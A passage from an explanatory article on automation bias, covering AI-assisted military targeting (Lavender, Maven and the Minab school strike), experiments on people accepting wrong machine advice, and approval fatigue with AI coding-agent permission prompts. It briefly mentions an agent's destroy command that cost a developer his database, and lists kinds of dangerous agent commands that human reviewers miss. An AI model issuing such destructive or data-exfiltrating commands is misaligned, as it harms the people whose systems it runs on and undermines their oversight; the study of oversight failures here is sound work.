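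Their reading shifts the dispute from the approver to the commanders' policy. If commanders had decided to accept a given chance of error, an officer who approved a doubtful name was following that policy, and a longer look at the screen would have changed little. Israel's use of Lavender in its targeting is not seriously in doubt, but no public record establishes how long officers typically spent on a name or how many wrong names they removed.

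### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 dead, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

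They agree that the strike rested on a false belief that the building was a military site. It had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes how it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the American military with intelligence, still labelled it a military site. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to create the target coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

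The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

Early accounts largely blamed human error rather than AI for the school strike in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of March 11 in which officials said new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike, but with only outdated information they had little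 reason to doubt the target. Albergotti argued that software might have prevented the strike, since even a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave reporters a less favourable account, saying that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 streams of data and helps commanders choose and rank targets. The school was entered into Maven under its old military label, along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why.

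Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But there was some basis for expecting the software to catch such deficiencies. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, explains in Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that targeting platforms of this kind include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks, provided planners configure them properly. It is not publicly known whether Maven had such a function in use for this target. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that after the strike Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. That suggests the February version did not do this, or did it less well.

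The March and September accounts can be reconciled because they concern different stages. The March account concerns the false label, which people created and failed to correct over a decade. The September account concerns why nobody caught it before the launch. If staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound, they made an omission error.

Old data can cause this kind of error without any AI. Just Security notes that American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. It adds that a military lawyer reviewing the Minab target from the same outdated label would not have discovered the error. Each reviewer would have relied on the same false premise, as Citibank's three approvers did. To show that Maven made things worse, investigators would need evidence that the same staff, using the same database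 without Maven, would have looked at recent imagery. The statements from unnamed officials about an unpublished inquiry suggest this but do not prove it.

Haste and missing staff offer a competing explanation. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the demand for a strike on that scale left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times found it unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

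United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They said the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has announced no discipline. Officials told reporters that the internal report had been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said officially in October that the investigation was still going on. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days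 would not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

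## How often do people accept a wrong recommendation?

Experimenters can compare people who have a machine's recommendation with people who do not, which is impossible for the Minab strike because it can't be repeated without Maven. They can also make the recommendation wrong on purpose. In their studies, the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted ranges from about 8%, for military cadets identifying aircraft, to nearly 100%, for pilots who saw a false engine-fire message in a simulator. The results differ partly because the tasks differed and partly because the researchers counted different things.

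### What the researchers count

In the cleanest design, a person examines the evidence and records an answer. Researchers then show a recommendation they know to be wrong, and the person keeps or changes the answer. A change from right to wrong is a commission error. The advice very probably caused it, since the same person had just answered correctly from the same evidence. The error rate is the number of these errors divided by the number of times someone with a right answer saw wrong advice. A few people will change their minds on any second look, so researchers should also ask some participants to reconsider without advice.

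Most approvers, however, see the machine's proposal before they have formed a view. Committing to an answer first may protect people from accepting wrong advice, so this design may understate the error rate at a real approval screen. It also misses omission errors, because nobody can switch answers in response to advice that never appeared.

A less precise method compares people who receive advice with people who do not. Suppose 80 of 100 pharmacists choose the right dose unaided, but only 60 of another 100 do so after seeing a wrong recommendation. The recommendation reduced the number of correct answers by 20. About 20 of the 40 pharmacists who erred would have erred anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. If the first 100 pharmacists had received correct advice, perhaps 95 would have been right, and the apparent reduction would have been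 35.

Accepting a wrong recommendation is not always automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an error as automation bias only if the person could have found evidence against the machine's output. By this definition, a pilot who follows a bad instruction when every instrument agrees with it is unlucky rather than biased. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so they doubt that Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, is an example of automation bias. They argue that if officers had no time to verify a name, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system.

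### Students and pilots in simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was sometimes wrong.

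Each student faced 100 events. The aid was silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events on which it was silent, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

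The published summary of the experiment states that the unaided students did better on a monitoring task. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the full results, which Skitka gives in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, favour the aid overall:

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
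| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Subtracting the other rows from the total gives the figure of about 6.)

People using the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. At those rates, it would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about one event in five, though people might well have watched a worse aid more closely. A machine can therefore be useful even when its users make commission errors at a high rate. In a second experiment, 144 students working alone or in pairs followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions, or 54%.

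Students with a few minutes' practice may lack the habit of cross-checking, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots who already flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Aviation Today describes trials by this research group in which pilots on simulated flights received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

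So the pilots knew the right rule but broke it, some perhaps without realising. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An operator who tells an accident investigator what they checked may therefore be sincere but wrong. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although those who reported feeling accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

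These pilots were not compared with an unaided group, but pilots in an earlier simulator study were. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. About a quarter of the pilots would probably have shut down the wrong engine without the automated checklist, so it can account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

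The form of the advice also affects how much harm it does when it is wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Correct output from either aid improved the pilots' decisions, and wrong output worsened them, even though the pilots could feel from the aircraft's motion that something did not fit. Wrong output did more damage when it included a recommended action, which is what most approval screens present.

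### Doctors, and whether experience helps

Organisations often give routine approvals to junior staff, so it matters whether inexperienced people accept wrong advice more often. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists reading mammograms with recommendations from a decision-support system. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them.

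Jovchevski and colleagues, who report these findings, warn against generalising from them, because experienced pilots in the 1998 cockpit study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Both results can be right. A junior radiologist has less knowledge with which to challenge a wrong recommendation, while a veteran pilot has more knowledge but has also spent years watching an alarm system that rarely missed anything. If that is the reason, an organisation that replaced junior approvers with senior ones would catch more bad proposals but might miss more of the problems that the machine failed to flag.

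Another possible protection is to train people about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

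Three assessors, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

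These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained model errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the difference in first-choice diagnoses would be about 29 points in the cases with errors, and doctors would still have put the right diagnosis first in roughly six out of ten of them.

Even that figure does not measure how many doctors the model misled. Everyone in the comparison group had correct advice, so a doctor in the other group who ignored the flawed recommendations would still have lacked the help of correct ones. A third group working without the model would have separated the harm done by bad advice from the lack of good advice. Because every participant had taken the 20-hour course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that it did not make 22 doctors immune to flawed advice.

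### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues came closer to the cleanest design. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age, from nine countries, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They recorded an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

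The researchers counted errors only on the easier images, where participants could check the answer against a guide. On the harder ones a distinguishing feature was hidden, so a person who took bad advice might have had no evidence against it. Members of the public switched to follow wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These seem to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. Both pairs of figures probably still understate how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, because they appear to include people whose first answer was already wrong.

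Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain their lower rate, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and sex, but the model could not adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI tools had spread widely.

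The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still under test (4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate under either description.

Cadets and members of the public both kept their first answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The researchers counted this as algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

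### Does it matter that the advice came from a machine?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may fix on it just as firmly as one who reads it in a chatbot's reply. If so, a fall in accuracy after wrong AI advice is evidence that misinformation misleads people, not that they are especially susceptible to it when it comes from a machine.

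The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot show whether doctors would have accepted the same wrong diagnoses from a human, because nobody in it received them from one. The same objection applies to the radiologists' results and to the commission errors in the flight experiments. The omission errors are harder to explain as misinformation, because the aid gave no false information when it failed to announce an event. But its silence implied that all was well, and students might have relaxed just as much if a human lookout had kept quiet.

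To answer the objection, researchers have to show everyone the same wrong advice and vary only its stated source. Kahn and colleagues did this in part. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials when the adviser was an algorithm and 11.1% when it was a human analyst. For cadets, the rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, which supports the objection, although these figures combine right and wrong advice. The researchers selected the 702 people from a survey of about 9,000 adults, and in the full survey the difference between human and AI advice was significant.

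In June 2026, Megalokonomou, Goulas and Sotirakopoulos published a larger test of the label alone in *PNAS Nexus*. They gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece the same student work with a deliberately wrong grade, telling some that another teacher had assigned it and the others that an AI system had. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the label made little difference when the grade was too generous, but that when it was too harsh, teachers were substantially less likely to correct it if they believed it came from an AI system. Megalokonomou attributes this to people seeing strictness in a machine as a sign of competence.

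This result answers the objection for harsh grades but not for generous ones. With the work and the grade held constant, the AI label alone reduced corrections of harsh grades, so some of the deference was specifically to a machine. Monash Business School reports the effect as a 22% widening of the "grading fairness gap", a relative measure that can't be converted into a catch rate.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Youth and technical confidence often go together, so the finding does not establish that junior staff defer because they are junior. It is evidence against choosing approvers for their enthusiasm about the tools.

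The objection matters little to an employer who wants to know how many wrong recommendations people will accept, because the damage is the same whatever their reason for accepting them. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because if any confident wrong statement misleads people, replacing the software with a human adviser who makes the same mistakes will not help.

### Mental shortcut or excess trust

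Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations of automation bias. One is that people save effort by relying on the machine's output instead of searching the evidence themselves. The other is that they trust the machine more than its reliability warrants, perhaps because they think it is more capable than they are. Jovchevski and colleagues pair these explanations with two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting the evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

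Skitka tried to tell the explanations apart by giving people the information so that they didn't have to look for it. She asked 70 students to imagine a damaged aircraft whose computer told them to shut down one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. She told them how reliable each source was, for example 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges, and varied the figures over 18 choices. On average, the students favoured neither source. They chose the more reliable one, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. If excess trust in computers had made them discount the gauges, they would have favoured the computer even here. A similar test with 69 students and a car's warning system also found no preference on average.

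Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments had mostly failed to check. The students judged the aid's instructions to be right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid can hardly explain why they followed most of its wrong instructions. But trust played some part, since students who believed the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. The averages in the imagined emergencies also hid individual differences, as some people consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges.

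Experiments that recorded what participants looked at also suggest that people use the aid as a shortcut instead of checking for themselves. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on it, depending on the study. Most of those who did had skipped at least some of the readings they needed to verify it. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, checked less.

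Manzey and colleagues' own experiments suggested that a person can also open the right display and look at the contradicting figure without taking it in. This falls between the weak and strong forms, because the person consulted the evidence but did not realize what it meant. The pilots who remembered signs that were not there may be another example, and the Citigroup trader who approved an accurate total of $196 billion may have made a similar error.

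The distinction affects blame. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence, and strong automation bias with an operator who gives up the duty to exercise their own judgement. Neither description fits someone who looked but did not notice the error. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err and lead organisations to prescribe training or new procedures that do not address some of the causes.

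### When accepting everything is sensible

Always following a machine's recommendations is sometimes the best policy, even though it occasionally leads to an error. Suppose an aid sorts proposed payments into good and bad and is right 95% of the time, while a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 14% of cases, made up of 9.5% where only the aid is right and 4.5% where only the reviewer is. The aid is therefore right in about two of every three disagreements, and a reviewer who always defers to it gets 95% of cases right, compared with 90% for one who never does. An experimenter who showed the deferring reviewer a wrong recommendation would record a switch from right to wrong and might call it bias, although deferring was the better policy.

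For review to improve on the aid, the reviewer has to be able to tell the aid's errors from its correct answers. Let *c* be the catch rate, and let *f* be the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. In every 1,000 cases the aid is wrong in 50 and right in 950, so review adds to the number of right results only if

50 × *c* > 950 × *f*, or *c* > 19 × *f*

The reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Several reviewers with the same aid would do as follows:

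| Reviewer | Catch rate | Correct advice rejected | Right results per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 950 |
| Always uses their own judgement | 90% | 10% | 900 |
| Often hesitates but spots little | 20% | 2% | 941 |
| Overrides only on strong evidence | 60% | 1% | about 970 |

The reviewer with the highest catch rate has the worst results, because they catch 45 wrong recommendations but also reject 95 correct ones. The reviewer who overrides only on strong evidence catches fewer wrong recommendations but rejects only nine or ten correct ones. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct recommendations, even catching every wrong one would not make up for the correct ones lost.

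This arithmetic does not excuse the students in the flight experiment. Their gauges were always right, so a student who checked them could have caught every wrong instruction without rejecting a correct one, though checking took some attention. The arithmetic applies better to the members of the public in the aircraft experiment, who had little skill of their own. However, the advice they received was right only about half the time, and nobody had told them that.

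The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which is seldom true of high-leverage actions. If letting a bad action through does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good one, review does more good than harm once *c* exceeds 0.19 × *f*. A reviewer who wrongly blocks 10% of good actions then needs to catch only more than 1.9% of bad ones, before counting the time spent on review. Grigorev would have lost little by refusing his agent's destroy command, since he could have approved it a few minutes later.

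## Do time pressure and repeated approvals make people miss more?

Checking a recommendation takes much longer than following it. Deadlines should therefore make people follow machines more often and miss more of their errors, because time spent checking is taken from the rest of the job. A long run of approval requests could have the same effect, since the checks add up and nearly all of them find nothing wrong. Experiments on deadlines give mixed results. The figures on repeated approvals fit the prediction better, but the most striking ones come from a company that was justifying a change to its own product.

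### Deadlines

A deadline also makes people worse at the task itself, so an aid that is less accurate than an unhurried person may be more accurate than a hurried one. In that case, it is right to follow the aid more often under time pressure. If the aid is less accurate than even the hurried person, following it more often does harm.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task, with an aid that was highly reliable for some and less reliable for others. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. Rice and Keller had already reported greater dependence under time pressure in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

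Results were different for airport luggage screening. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave participants either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, with or without an automated aid. When the aid's advice appeared before people inspected the image, the shorter time harmed performance both with and without the aid. When the advice appeared after their own inspection, the shorter time harmed only the people without an aid. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

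Later researchers have cited this study as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, but its main results concern performance. Hurried people can perform badly either because they ignore good advice or because they barely look at the image. In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matched missiles to missions with the help of a planning program. Under time pressure they used the program significantly more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. The more frequent use does not show that they accepted the program's answers unchecked.

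### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how often wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer, with and without a countdown. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells.

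The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with a real AI system's figure on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI system to the wrong side. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to change a wrong answer to a right one. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The 7% understates how often wrong advice changed a right answer to a wrong one, because the 560 estimates include those where the advice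 was correct.

Of the 38 overturned answers, 19 came under the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make these errors more frequent in this experiment. It did seem to make them larger, since they were on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

Neither comparison is strong, because each rests on two groups of 19 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference in size is about six points, so a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The equal counts are also compatible with a true rise or fall in frequency of about four percentage points, so a rise from 7% to 11% under the countdown might have gone unnoticed.

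Better evidence comes from a measure that uses nearly all the estimates:

Weight on advice = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

An expert who estimates 20% alone, sees 40% from the AI system and settles on 30% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (*p* = 0.017). Experts with more years in the profession gave the advice less weight.

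Some of that movement may have nothing to do with AI. A person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will often give different answers, and no expert repeated the task without advice. The formula also counts a move away from the advice as weight on it, so an expert who drops from 20% to 15% after seeing advice of 40% has a weight of 0.17. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, which could account for part of the increase.

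Differences between the tasks help to explain the mixed results. A drone operator who has to say whether a target is present must accept or reject the aid's answer, so an operator who relies on the aid more will accept its answer more often. A pathologist estimating a percentage can move part of the way towards the advice, so a countdown can make wrong advice shift estimates further without pushing more of them across the 25% line. Pathologists also normally make this estimate after a brief look, so a ten-second limit may hardly have hurried them. The aids differed in reliability too, which determines whether relying on them more does harm.

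A countdown is also an unusual kind of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel short of time because samples are piling up, not because each one is timed. Cigna's doctors had no countdown either, and they still rushed through claims.

### Why people miss rare dangers

A large number of requests creates time pressure by itself. A developer who gets 200 permission prompts a day and takes 30 seconds on each spends an hour and 40 minutes on them. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, even ten-second checks add up to nearly three hours for each dangerous prompt.

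Rarity also changes what a suspicious sign means, as it did with the Patriot's alarms. Suppose dangerous commands are 20 times as likely as safe ones to look odd. If a third of commands are dangerous, an odd-looking one is dangerous about 91% of the time. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, an odd-looking one is dangerous only about 2% of the time. A developer has good reason to block an odd-looking command where danger is common. Where danger is rare, a developer with the same knowledge will usually be right to assume the same command is harmless, but will also approve most of the dangerous commands that look odd, because they look no different from the harmless odd ones.

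For a high-leverage action, though, a 2% chance of a disaster such as losing a database is worth a minute of checking. Developers don't learn this from experience, because one who approves odd-looking commands without checking will save time on about 49 of every 50 and may work for months before a dangerous one appears.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person handles more approval requests. Part of the decline may be automation complacency rather than tiredness, so a break may not fully restore scrutiny.

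### Approvals in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people respond to permission prompts in Claude Code, the agent Grigorev was using when he lost his database. Users reject 3% of these prompts, compared with 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively, although it also says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which careful users would approve too. The figure for plans shows that users still read some of what they are asked to approve. But they can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore does not measure a difference in attention.

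Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. People may do this because they are tired of the prompts or because they trust the agent, but the figures do not distinguish between the two.

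To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

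The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% is large, but fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the overall failure. If every tester had been as alert as those who saw the command early, the catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%, and testers would still have approved more than four out of five dangerous commands. Most testers who missed the command would probably have missed it even when fresh. They may have brought the habit of clicking yes from earlier work, or failed to recognise the danger even when they read the text.

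Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late percentages come from different people. Someone who approves prompts without reading them will get through 50 sooner than someone who studies each one. The late group would therefore contain more people who approve without reading, unless the researchers chose the moment of the test at random and allowed for each person's pace. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, which makes the 5% hard to assess.

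With so many testers, chance adds little uncertainty to the overall figure (the 95% confidence interval is about 11.5% to 15.7%). The study's conditions are a bigger concern. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, and they may have assumed that the test environment was safe. People guarding their own work might catch more. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

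Planting one command per person is closer to ordinary work than a test full of threats, but a single result is weak evidence about any individual, since a tester who missed that command might have stopped the next five. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers rejected. If they rejected about 3%, as users do with prompts in general, then the 5% catch rate late in the session means they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. This comparison is rough because testers and ordinary users may differ.

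Anthropic published the study to explain why an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default, so a low human catch rate supported its case. The number may still be right, but no independent group has repeated the experiment yet. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A game with many threats

People do much better when they know that threats are coming. In a browser game from the website Scale X (scalex.dev), players approve or deny an AI agent's commands under time pressure. The site's analysis, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

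The game tells players to look for threats, and about 34% of its commands are threats. Both features should raise the catch rate. The score should also raise it by penalising mistakes, and people who choose to play a game about dangerous commands are probably interested in them, which should help too. The gap between the two studies is consistent with rarity making threats harder to catch, but it doesn't show how much rarity contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to give some players a threat in every third command and others one in every hundred, and keep everything else the same.

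How often players missed a threat depended on how dangerous it looked:

| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | Opening the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

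The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. It runs a script stored in the project, and such scripts are normally harmless. In the game, the history just above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside server, but the command itself did not. Players missed three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

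High catch rates in the game also meant more safe commands blocked. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some players blocked everything. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files. At work, perhaps one command in 1,000 is dangerous, so a developer who blocked one safe command in five would refuse about 200 harmless commands for every threat.

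Players missed more threats towards the end of a run, whatever its length. An average run had only about ten decisions, too few to cause the fatigue that might set in after 50 prompts. The game's author suggests that players may have rushed as the clock ran down. If so, this is evidence about time pressure rather than repeated approvals.

### What developers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

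In these accounts, developers often face deadlines and many approval requests at the same time. One developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another said that reading every request defeats the purpose of using an agent, since it means clicking on something every ten seconds. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

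These answers are self-reported and probably generous. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, even allowing for their artificial setting. About 77% said they were more careful when an agent asked to change or delete something or to gain extra privileges. The game's players also caught obviously destructive commands most often. But most of Anthropic's testers approved planted commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Knowing which kinds of request need attention may not help much when people have stopped reading the requests.

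### When more review makes things worse

An organisation that worries about dangerous actions may be tempted to send every action to a person. If the person's catch rate falls as the requests mount up, this can let more danger through than sending fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out when this happens, using a simulated reviewer. A program scores each action for risk, approves those below a chosen threshold and sends the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, which is their catch rate at a given moment, depends on how many requests they have already handled:

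*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the request's position in the sequence and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention declines. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfectly reliable up to the 25th request. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

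A small example shows the effect. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the program that scores them is good but imperfect. The ten actions it rates riskiest include five of the dangerous ones, and the top 40 include nine. Suppose also that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue. With a capacity of 25, the results are:

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions let through |
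|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | about 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | about 4.4 |

With ten requests, the reviewer is alert but sees only five of the ten dangerous actions. With all 100, they see all ten but approve more than four of them. Sending 40 catches the most, since the number caught is the number of dangerous actions sent multiplied by the reviewer's average reliability. Going from 40 requests to 100 raises the number of dangerous actions sent by 11% but cuts average reliability by about 41%.

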